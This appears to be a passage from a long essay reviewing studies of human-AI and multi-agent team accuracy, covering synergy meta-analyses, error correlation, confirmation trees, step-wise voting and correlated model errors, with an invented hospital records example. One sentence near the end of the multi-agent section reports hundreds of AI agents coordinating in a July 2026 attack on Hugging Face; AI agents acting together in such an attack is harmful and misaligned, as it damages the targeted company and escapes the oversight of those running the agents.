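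Even a large experiment may lack the arms needed to detect synergy. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, so no one worked alone. Each pair had 40 minutes to produce adverts for a think tank's annual report, and the agent could write text, choose images and chat. People paired with an agent submitted 50% more adverts each than people paired with another person. Independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, they found no clear difference in clicks, cost per click or viewing time.

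The 50% gain is per person. The published totals imply that a person with an agent made about 5.8 adverts and each member of a human pair made about 3.8, so a human pair made about a third more in total than a person with an agent. The teams with an agent were therefore more productive only if the agent isn't counted as a worker.

Nobody in the experiment worked alone, as Ju and Aral acknowledge, and the agent could not submit adverts by itself. The results therefore show what happens when an agent replaces a human colleague, but can't establish either augmentation or synergy. Ju and Aral also excluded 83 human pairs, 14% of the total, because one partner dropped out, which hides one of the risks of depending on a person.

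### Two meta-analyses of people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported results for people alone, AI alone and the team. It expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

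Most of these experiments used older systems that sort cases into categories. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the results may not apply to collaboration with current AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update that covers only generative AI, partly answers this concern. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the figures for the update.

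| | 2024, mostly without generative AI | 2026, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (g, with 95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (g, with 95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Comparisons behind the augmentation figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Comparisons behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, an augmentation of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. A synergy of −0.35 means the average team scored about a third of a standard deviation below its better member. The intervals for the two synergy figures overlap, so there is no good evidence that teams have become worse. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed outlying experiments from the newer data, the loss shrank to 0.20 standard deviations.

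Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone. In the other 88%, a team could have done much worse than its AI without anyone noticing. Those 54 may also be unusual, so the average loss in them may not apply to the rest.

The 2024 results depended heavily on which member was stronger. Teams outperformed both members when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The update found more augmentation, or improvement over people working alone, when the AI was stronger. These findings are compatible because a team can do better than its human members alone and still do worse than its AI alone.

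Results also varied with the type of task. In the 2024 data, teams performed worse when they chose between fixed options (−0.27) and may have performed better when they created something, such as text or an image (0.19, not clearly different from zero). In the update, teams that divided the labour, for example by handling different subtasks, showed more augmentation and more synergy. The 2024 data were barely enough to test this, since only three experiments had assigned subtasks in advance.

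These patterns can guide new experiments but don't establish causes. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately, without correcting for the number of tests. Studies that divide the labour may also use easier tasks or better models. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference in 2024 but were associated with more augmentation in 2026.

The results behind these averages also vary widely. For synergy, I² (the share of variation between results that sampling error can't explain) was 98% in 2024 and 94% in 2026. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own team will perform a third of a standard deviation worse, or that it will perform worse at all.

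The automated update could contain errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. An agent from a different model family rechecked the figures extracted from another 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even if that agent overlooked nothing, up to about 10% of all the papers could contain such an error. The update also excludes work that has not passed peer review, so it lags behind the newest models.

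### How a weaker partner lowers a team's accuracy

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. If the AI is better than the person, the team does worse than the AI would alone when the person overrules its right answers more often than she corrects its wrong ones. If the person is better, she does worse than she would alone when she gives up right answers for the AI's wrong ones.

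Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In one task, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%. In another task, people identified birds in photographs. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%.

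The accuracy scores give a rough estimate of how often participants chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's, assuming that people and AI made mistakes independently and that the team always adopted one of the two answers. For the hotel reviews, exactly one answer would have been right in 48% of cases, and in 69% of those it would have been the AI's. To beat the AI, participants had to choose correctly in more than 69% of those cases, but the team's score implies that they did so in only about 60%. For the birds, participants who always trusted their own answer would have been right in 61% of the cases where exactly one answer was right, and they actually chose correctly in about 86%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

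*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Donahue and colleagues of limits on what a team can achieve by choosing between its members. Their model divides cases into types and gives each member an error rate for each type. The team can't beat both members if one is at least as good as the other on every type, or if neither member's error rate varies between types. The model leaves out any ability to tell good answers from bad within a type. For example, a clerk who is worse than the AI at matching every kind of record might still notice which of the AI's matches look wrong.

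Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, model a team in which two members each answer a yes-or-no question and state their confidence, and a rule combines their responses into a team answer. They conclude that the team can beat both members only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a certain threshold. If both members are right only slightly more than half the time, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy. In image recognition data, pairs below the calculated threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which was not clearly different from zero. Gains were also larger when one member was much better than the other at detecting its own errors.

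The model assumes that each member's evidence follows a normal distribution, that confidence is reasonably well calibrated and that no member tires or learns. It doesn't cover discussions in which people and AI reach an answer that neither had proposed.

The threshold needs checking before anyone relies on it. Guo and colleagues write that two members with 80% accuracy need an error correlation below 0.8. But their formula gives a threshold of 3.2 in that case, which would never rule out a gain because no correlation can exceed 1. They say the formula is exact only near 50% accuracy and leave the full derivation to an extended version. The invented hospital team, which is right 99% of the time, is far outside that range.

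### Dividing the cases between people and AI

If people choose badly between their own answers and the AI's, a team may do better by deciding in advance who handles which cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with true and false statements. Each statement had a calibrated probability of being true, which was derived from GPT-4o's assessments.

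In the first round, each participant saw these probabilities and judged 30 statements, with a link to a web search. Agarwal and colleagues used the results to estimate V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly when the AI's probability is x. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide alone wherever

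V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% probability of being true. If people who see that figure classify such statements correctly only 90% of the time, their involvement lowers accuracy by five percentage points. When the AI gives a probability of 50%, it does no better than chance, so any knowledge a person has will help.

People did worse than the AI on statements where the AI was confident, at both ends of the scale, so the best plan was to let the AI decide those statements and give people the uncertain ones. In the second round, each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The predicted accuracy of each arrangement was within 1.6 points of its actual accuracy.

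Dividing the statements this way produced synergy, because it was more accurate than having either the AI or people decide them all. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they handled made no clear difference. Nearly all of the benefit came from sending each statement to the right member rather than from advice.

Agarwal and colleagues attributed the problem mainly to overconfidence. Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but too much to what they had found out themselves. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, although this had little effect on accuracy. An earlier experiment with radiologists, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), also supported assigning most cases to either a person or AI alone, and few to a person with AI assistance.

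The benefit may disappear with a better model. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with assessments from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best plan still gave people some statements, though far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They ran no new experiment, and their estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability the same way whichever model produced it. Still, a hospital that has demonstrated synergy should rerun the AI-alone arm whenever it changes its agents.

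Dividing cases also requires evidence that the AI is right more often when it is more confident. The hospital would need experts to judge a sample of its agents' answers before it released the confident ones without review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies when to release an agent's answer and when to pass it to an expert, and derives a lower bound on the human effort required.

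### From single decisions to long projects

Almost all of this evidence concerns decisions that don't affect one another. About 85% of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from choices between fixed options, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that whether one statement is true doesn't affect whether the next one is. Neither meta-analysis gives a separate figure for dependent decisions, so the number of studies that involve them is unknown.

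*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports a rare experiment with linked steps. Its 233 participants checked facts through a sequence of smaller tasks with AI help. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI alone. That matches the usual pattern, but checking one fact in several steps involves far fewer decisions than a project with 100 of them.

In a long project, comparing the arms on single decisions can give the wrong answer. Suppose the invented team's agents work alone and never repair a mistake, so their project succeeds 37% of the time. A person then joins them and overrules enough right answers to raise the mistake rate from 1% to 1.2%, but she also reviews earlier work and repairs 10% of the outstanding mistakes at each decision. By the repair model, the project now succeeds about 89% of the time. A test on separate decisions would show a small loss from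 including her, because she would have no earlier work to repair.

A team that decides each case better than its AI alone might still lose more through poor handoffs than it gains from better decisions. Each arm therefore has to carry out the same chain from start to finish, and the AI working alone needs the same tools and the same chances to correct itself as the team.

A person can also make a team safer while lowering its average accuracy. Suppose that in 10,000 decisions the agents alone make 100 mistakes, five of them grave, such as attaching a record to the wrong patient. A reviewer catches four of the grave mistakes and ten of the others, but introduces 30 minor ones. The total rises from 100 to 116, so the team is less accurate than the agents alone. But the chance that a project of 100 decisions contains a grave mistake falls from 4.9% to 1.0%. If a hospital removed the reviewer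 because the team showed no synergy, grave mistakes would become about five times as common.

It is unclear whether real reviewers behave like this. Yan's participants blocked public posts far more often than phone calls, which suggests that people notice obvious risks. But Rahman and colleagues found many unsafe actions at steps that annotators had marked as correct. Neither study compared grave failures across people alone, AI alone and teams.

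That comparison would be difficult in an ordinary trial. If grave mistakes occur five times in 10,000 decisions, a trial of 1,000 decisions would more often than not contain none. The hospital could plant the same grave mistakes in all three arms and report the results by severity, alongside the unplanted mistakes each arm makes.

### Synergy as evidence of reliability

Synergy and reliability are separate properties of a team. If an AI never makes a mistake, a team that always follows it is perfectly reliable but has no synergy, because no team can beat the AI. If a person is right 55% of the time, an AI 60% and their team 65%, the team has synergy but is still wrong 35% of the time.

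In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) use this distinction to defend synergy, which they call complementarity, against the disappointing record. They start from computational reliabilism, the view that someone is justified in accepting a computer-based result if the process that produced it is reliable. They treat the person, the AI and their way of working together as one process. A patient deciding whether to accept the team's result can't check whether it is right this time, but can ask how the team has performed before.

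In this account, a record of synergy is one indicator of reliability. Other indicators concern technical performance, such as whether results hold up after an update and whether people overrule the AI in the right cases. A second group concerns the standards of the field, including whether the team was tested under the conditions it will work in. A third covers training, monitoring and clear responsibility for mistakes.

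Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report how large the gain is, how much time and effort it takes, and whether it holds for different groups of people. A hospital team might do better overall than both its people and its agents working alone, yet do worse than either for patients whose names have several spellings. The overall figure would not show this, and those patients would bear most of the risk of a wrong match.

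This argument is a good answer to anyone who would reject a team merely because it fails to beat its AI. However, it is philosophical, includes no experiment, and doesn't settle how much each indicator should count. A hospital could misuse it by using training certificates and audit plans to excuse a measured loss of accuracy. Such practices are better evidence that a measured failure rate will stay the same than that it is low.

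## Combining judgments whose errors may coincide

A team that does worse than its AI alone might do better if its members judged each case separately and then combined their answers. If three members are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five such members, it is right 94% of the time. But if the members are all wrong on the same cases, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many members vote.

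### Measuring error correlation

Error correlation can be measured only if the team members judge the same cases without seeing one another's answers and someone establishes which answers are right. Suppose a clerk and an AI agent each review 1,000 pairs of hospital records and decide, for each pair, whether both records belong to the same patient. Experts then determine the correct answer for every pair.

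| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk right | 720 | 80 |
| Clerk wrong | 80 | 120 |

Each of them is wrong on 200 pairs. If their mistakes were independent, the agent would be wrong on 20% of the clerk's 200 mistakes, so both would be wrong on 40 pairs. In fact both are wrong on 120. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and b is the share of cases on which both are wrong,

error correlation = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

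Here the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they always fall on the same cases. It is negative if one member tends to be right where the other is wrong, which is best for a team. When both members have the same error rate, the correlation equals Cohen's kappa.

The calculation has to use whether each answer was right, not the answers themselves. If half the pairs are true matches, and the clerk and the agent are each right 80% of the time with independent mistakes, they give the same answer 68% of the time. Kappa computed on their answers would be 0.36, because both answers depend on whether the pair is a true match.

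The measured error correlation also depends on which cases are used. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and the clerk and the agent each get 40% of the hard ones wrong, independently. Their error correlation is 0 on the hard pairs but 0.25 over all pairs, because both make all their mistakes on the hard half. A hospital that measured the correlation only on difficult records would therefore underestimate it for its ordinary work.

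Coinciding mistakes are hard to measure when mistakes are rare. If both members are wrong 1% of the time and their error correlation is 0.2, they will both be wrong on about two cases in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on one in 10,000. These rates are hard to tell apart in a test of 1,000 cases, so the test needs either many more cases or seeded mistakes.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

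Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a simple way to combine human and AI judgments on yes-or-no questions. A person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Each final answer is therefore one that at least one person chose.

If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and all their mistakes are independent, then

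accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person chooses the correct answer. If all three are 80% accurate, the sum is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128, or 89.6%. The second person decides only the 32% of cases where the first two differ, so the tree needs 1.32 human judgments per case.

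The tree is as accurate as a majority vote of three people, because it is a majority vote of three that stops once two members agree. Three people voting by the same rule would need 2.32 human judgments per case on average.

If the first person and the AI have an error correlation of 0.5, like the clerk and the agent, and the second person's errors remain independent, the first two are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 12%. The second person decides the remaining 16% and gets 80% of them right, so the tree's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.16 × 0.8, or 84.8%, and its gain over a single member is half what it was when all errors were independent.

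The first person and the AI are now both wrong on 12% of cases, up from 4%, and the second person never sees these cases. The loss would be easy to overlook. Disagreements fall by half, so the tree needs only 1.16 human judgments per case, and a manager who tracked how often the second person stepped in might conclude that the AI had improved. If the two people's mistakes also have a correlation of 0.5, the formula Berger and colleagues derive for dependent decisions gives an accuracy of 82.4%.

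Berger and colleagues then applied the tree to six existing datasets in which people and an AI had judged the same cases. Two were about diagnosing skin cancer from images, two about forecasting geopolitical events, one about spotting deepfake videos and one about predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. Nobody had used the tree in the original studies, so the researchers worked out what it would have decided for the possible pairs of people on each case.

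The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It even outperformed majority votes of 15 people. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets, as combinations of people and AI usually are in the meta-analyses.

This would be surprising if mistakes were independent. If people were right 80% of the time, the tree would then beat any AI with an accuracy below 94%. Correlation shrinks that range. With people at 80% and an AI at 85%, the tree would be right 91% of the time if mistakes were independent. With a kappa of 0.3 between the first person and the AI and 0.5 between the two people, the same formula gives 84.3%, slightly less than the AI alone. Berger and colleagues found positive correlations in the datasets, and when they put the measured values into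 their model, it correctly predicted that the tree would beat the human majority and lose to the AI.

If a hospital's rules require a person to approve every merged record, it can't use the AI alone, so the alternatives to the tree are other arrangements that include people. The tree also lets the hospital choose which kind of mistake to avoid. If the AI treats every doubtful pair as two different patients, the records merge only when both people independently say they match. This would leave more duplicates, but a duplicate is usually easier to repair than a wrong merge.

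### Independent judgment compared with AI advice

Most organisations use AI as an adviser, so that a person sees its answer before deciding. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with the tree on ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, examining colonoscopies and recognising fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points on the pooled data.

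Part of the gain comes from extra human work. The tree sent 22% to 49% of cases to a second person, depending on the dataset, while an advised person decided alone. A stricter comparison would also have given the advised person a colleague to consult on the same share of cases.

Disagreements between a person and the AI explain the rest. People who saw advice that contradicted their first judgment mostly kept that judgment. They adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The second person in the tree, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

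That 47% is evidence of correlated errors. In those disagreements, the first person was right and the AI was wrong. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, the second person would have done at least as well there as in the disagreements where the AI was right. Instead, the second person did worse than chance, so the cases that misled the AI evidently tended to mislead people too.

The tree was therefore 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. By these averages, its advantage would disappear if mistakes on cases the AI gets wrong did about three times as much harm as other mistakes. A hospital should find out which of its agents' mistakes are serious before it replaces advice with a tree.

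Explanations from the AI did not close the gap in most comparisons. Berger and colleagues had 16 sets of results in which the AI explained its advice, and the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The three where it was less accurate all came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. They were close to guessing, so they couldn't usefully break a tie.

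The tree also did much better when the second person was skilled. When one of the least accurate people decided first and one of the most accurate broke the ties, accuracy was 17 points higher than when the first person had AI advice. When another of the least accurate people broke the ties, accuracy was a point lower than with AI advice. A hospital could therefore reserve its senior staff for cases where a junior clerk and the AI disagree, provided that they are not also needed for cases where the two agree on a wrong answer.

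Medical diagnosis raises a further problem because a case can have many possible diagnoses, and two people who disagree with the AI may also disagree with each other. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Zöller and colleagues combined physicians' and language models' diagnoses of written cases, giving members different weights. Berger and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people's decisions are more correlated with other people's than with a machine's, and they found the same pattern in five of their own six datasets. This pattern is the main reason to expect a mixed group to outperform a group of doctors. But setting good weights requires data on each member's past accuracy, which a team moving a hospital's records for the first time doesn't have.

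### Voting on every step of a chain

In a long chain, a team can combine judgments at each step, before a wrong answer affects later steps. In the repair model of a chain, this lowers q, the chance of a new mistake. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined repeated answers from a single model, sampling at each step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

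Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The result is a sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. It contains k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones than the original, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. Every losing sequence has a winning partner of this kind, and therefore

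chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99% accuracy, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | 100 steps all succeed | A million steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | 37% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 99% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.99% | 36% |
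| 4 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.99% | 99% |

A lead of four takes just over four answers per step on average, because the first four almost always agree. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By this calculation, the invented hospital team could raise its chance of success from 37% to 99% by asking for each decision about twice.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, and required a lead of three. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run, and the run they report contained no mistakes.

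The task was unusually favourable. Every agent made a single move and saw only the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow, so none of them had to plan or remember anything. The researchers knew in advance how to divide the work into steps and what the right answer to each step was. This allowed them to measure p on a sample of moves and choose k before the main run. Because each answer was a short list of numbers, a program could also tell whether two answers matched. (A short program could also have solved the whole puzzle, as the researchers acknowledge. They wanted to test whether language models can carry out a very long procedure.)

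Few hospital decisions are like this. Two agents may describe the same plan for handling duplicate records in different words, so someone has to decide whether their votes agree. The team may discover only halfway through that the plan is missing a step. And the agents must vote on proposals before anyone acts on them, because an agent can't delete a record three times to compare the results.

Even in this puzzle, the model's errors were not fully independent. If they had been, Meyerson and colleagues would have expected the first two answers to both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. This happened on many more steps, especially when a program repaired badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them. Discarding answers that were badly formatted or too long made it happen less often. The researchers reasoned that such answers were signs of a confused model, and that one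 confused answer made another at the same step more likely.

One step took 18 votes to decide. In the published wrong answers for that step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Two of these answers made the same wrong move but recorded the resulting position differently, so they counted as different candidates and split the vote for that move. The right answer eventually won, but voting can select a wrong answer if the model makes such a misreading more often than not.

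Requiring a larger lead in the vote can't fix a step on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, because more votes only make that answer more certain to win. Suppose a fifth of the invented team's mistakes are of this kind, so that the agents always get 0.2% of decisions wrong, however many times they are asked. Voting can remove almost all the other mistakes, but the project's chance of success can't exceed 0.998^100, or 82%. Over a million steps, an average of one such decision per million would limit the chance of success to 37%.

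### Errors that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking different models solves this problem. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

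In the first set, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In the second set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A team that picks the two best models available may therefore pick two that make the same mistakes.

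This measure counts only the questions that both models got wrong, and shows how often they gave the same wrong answer. Error correlation covers all questions and reflects how often the models are wrong together. On a yes-or-no question, the measure would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong answer. Evaluating a voting scheme requires both figures, since a wrong answer wins only if several members are wrong at once and their wrong answers match.

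Random choice is also a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People would probably choose the same ones too. A mistake in the answer key would also produce agreement, because good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Such questions would make up a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models, which could explain part of their higher agreement. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

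A test of legal knowledge shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but counting votes doesn't reveal which one. When models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak members alone probably don't explain the majority's errors, since a majority of 15 independent voters would be right 95% of the time even if each were right only 70% of the time.

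Shared errors can also distort accuracy estimates when one model grades another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. If a hospital estimates its agents' error rate by having a related model grade them, the estimate will probably be too low.

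### How the structure of an agent team affects errors

Agents that work together can also pass on or catch one another's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, and gave teams and single agents the same total reasoning budget.

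In one structure, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In another, a lead agent divided the work and checked the results. In a third, the agents debated until they agreed, and the last combined a lead agent with messages between the other agents.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Failures compared with a single agent | Published "error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
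| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Lead agent | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Lead agent and messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The amplification figures in the last column estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. A value of 17.2 doesn't mean that separate agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The third column gives the ratio of failures, calculated from the completion rates, and its largest value is 1.18. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure had no clear relationship with performance.

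The result for separate agents isn't evidence against voting either, because those agents neither voted nor checked one another's work, and the program that joined their answers didn't compare them. Each agent also had a smaller budget than the single agent. The low score does suggest that collecting several answers achieves little unless somebody compares them.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, a team with a lead agent completed 63% of tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent. One agent could study company filings while another read the news, and neither had to wait for the other. In the Minecraft planning tasks, where each move depends on the one before, the same kind of team completed 28%, compared with 57% for a single agent. The team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do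 both almost instantly. It used its limited budget on messages.

A chain of dependent decisions is closer to the planning tasks. The hospital could use several agents to examine different departments' records at the same time, but splitting a sequence of linked decisions between them may reduce accuracy. Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. They consider this their most robust result, but the threshold comes from only six benchmarks, two of which used 20 tasks each. The reasoning budgets were also small, so a team with larger ones might do better.

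Mixing models didn't reliably help. Different models may make different errors, but a weaker model also makes more of them. Among 13 mixed teams on the web research benchmark, those with a lead agent scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored two points higher, which the researchers attribute mostly to the stronger member.

Agents may also coordinate when nobody intended them to. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents acted together in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A team therefore can't assume that agents it runs separately will behave independently.

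### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables several safeguards at once. For example, an aircraft with two fuel pumps has little protection against contaminated fuel if both pumps draw from the same tank. In a human-AI team, the safeguards are the team's checks, and the shared cause might be a misleading summary, a missing document or a model that every checking agent uses.

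Suppose two checks each miss 5% of mistakes. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of mistakes. Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats both. That cause alone lets through 1% of all mistakes. Each check also misses about 4% for unrelated reasons, and these misses coincide on 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of mistakes. Together the checks miss about 1.2% of mistakes, nearly five times the rate under independence.

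A third check of the same kind would hardly help. If the checks failed independently, three would miss about one mistake in 8,000. With the shared cause, they would still miss about 1%, because the third check fails along with the others. The hospital would gain more by replacing one of the two checks with one that the shared cause doesn't affect, even if the new check missed 10% of mistakes instead of 5%. If its misses were independent of the other check's, the pair would miss only 0.5%.

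The two checks' errors have a correlation of only about 0.19, but a given correlation inflates joint misses more when misses are rarer. For two members who are each wrong 20% of the time, a correlation of 0.19 makes joint mistakes 1.8 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. For checks that each miss 5%, joint misses are 4.6 times as common, and for checks that each miss 1%, about 20 times. Multiplying the miss rates therefore becomes a less reliable way to estimate joint misses as the individual checks improve.

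Whether a test reveals a shared cause of error depends on where the tester plants mistakes. Suppose the invented team exports the old hospital records to a file, and a person and a checking agent each compare the new records with that file. If the tester alters the new records, both checkers have a fair chance of noticing, and their misses may look independent. But if the export dropped a patient's allergy, the new record will match the file and neither checker can find the mistake. The tester therefore also has to plant some mistakes in a copy of the export, and at least one checker has to look at the old system directly.

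## Studying real teams over weeks and months

Planted mistakes and controlled comparisons test a team on chosen cases for a few hours. Moving a hospital's patient records could take months, and in that time the staff may tire or learn, the provider may replace the model, and the easy records may run out. To find out how reliable a team is under those conditions, researchers have to study it at work, starting with the project record from a single project.

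### The record of one project

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message that one scientist and a team of AI agents exchanged during experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Over three sessions and more than 50 active hours, the scientist and agents used an X-ray beam to map how tiny crystals pack together in thin films. The scientist set the goals and changed them along the way. A lead agent turned the goals into tasks, and specialist agents ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and reported the results.

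The 4,794 messages don't directly show who was responsible for what, because one message can contain several proposals and an idea may pass through several agents before it reaches the code. Luthra and colleagues therefore reconstructed who proposed each decision, who approved it and what evidence it relied on.

They used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most of this work. It first identified four kinds of event: ideas, which propose an action; decisions, which accept, postpone or reject one; findings, which establish a result; and corrections, which show that an earlier claim or action was wrong. It searched for events in two separate passes, and any event found in only one pass had to be confirmed by two of three further checks.

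The model then linked each decision to the ideas and findings behind it. It linked each correction to the original mistake, the message in which someone first noticed the mistake, and the message that reported the fix. A link counted only if two of three checks confirmed it. Finally, the model matched decisions with the changes agents made to program files, so a reader can follow an idea through to the code and the result.

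In one such chain, the team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, an error that was not visible in the settings file. The agent that chose the positions found the fault in its own program and fixed it.

| Corrections at Brookhaven | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
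|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Involved several participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Lead agent made the mistake | 61% | 45% | 45% |
| Lead agent caught it | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| A specialist agent caught it | 33% | 51% | 34% |
| Scientist made the mistake | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Scientist caught it | 20% | 9% | 18% |

The lead agent made the most mistakes, but its share of them was smaller than its share of the messages, which was 67% to 72%. It often caught its own mistakes. The scientist's recorded mistakes were mostly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value that was off by a factor of ten. The mistakes that the scientist caught often took scientific judgment or a look at the plots to notice, as when the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of crystal packing.

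Between 44% and 52% of decisions drew on somebody else's idea or evidence. This complicates giving each team member a separate reliability score, because about half of the decisions can't be credited to one member alone.

### Mistakes that nobody noticed

A correction enters such a record only when somebody notices a mistake. The 41% to 48% is therefore the lead agent's share of the catches, not its catch rate. The 392 corrections would imply about 436 mistakes in total if the team noticed 90% of them, or 980 if it noticed 40%, and the table would look the same in both cases.

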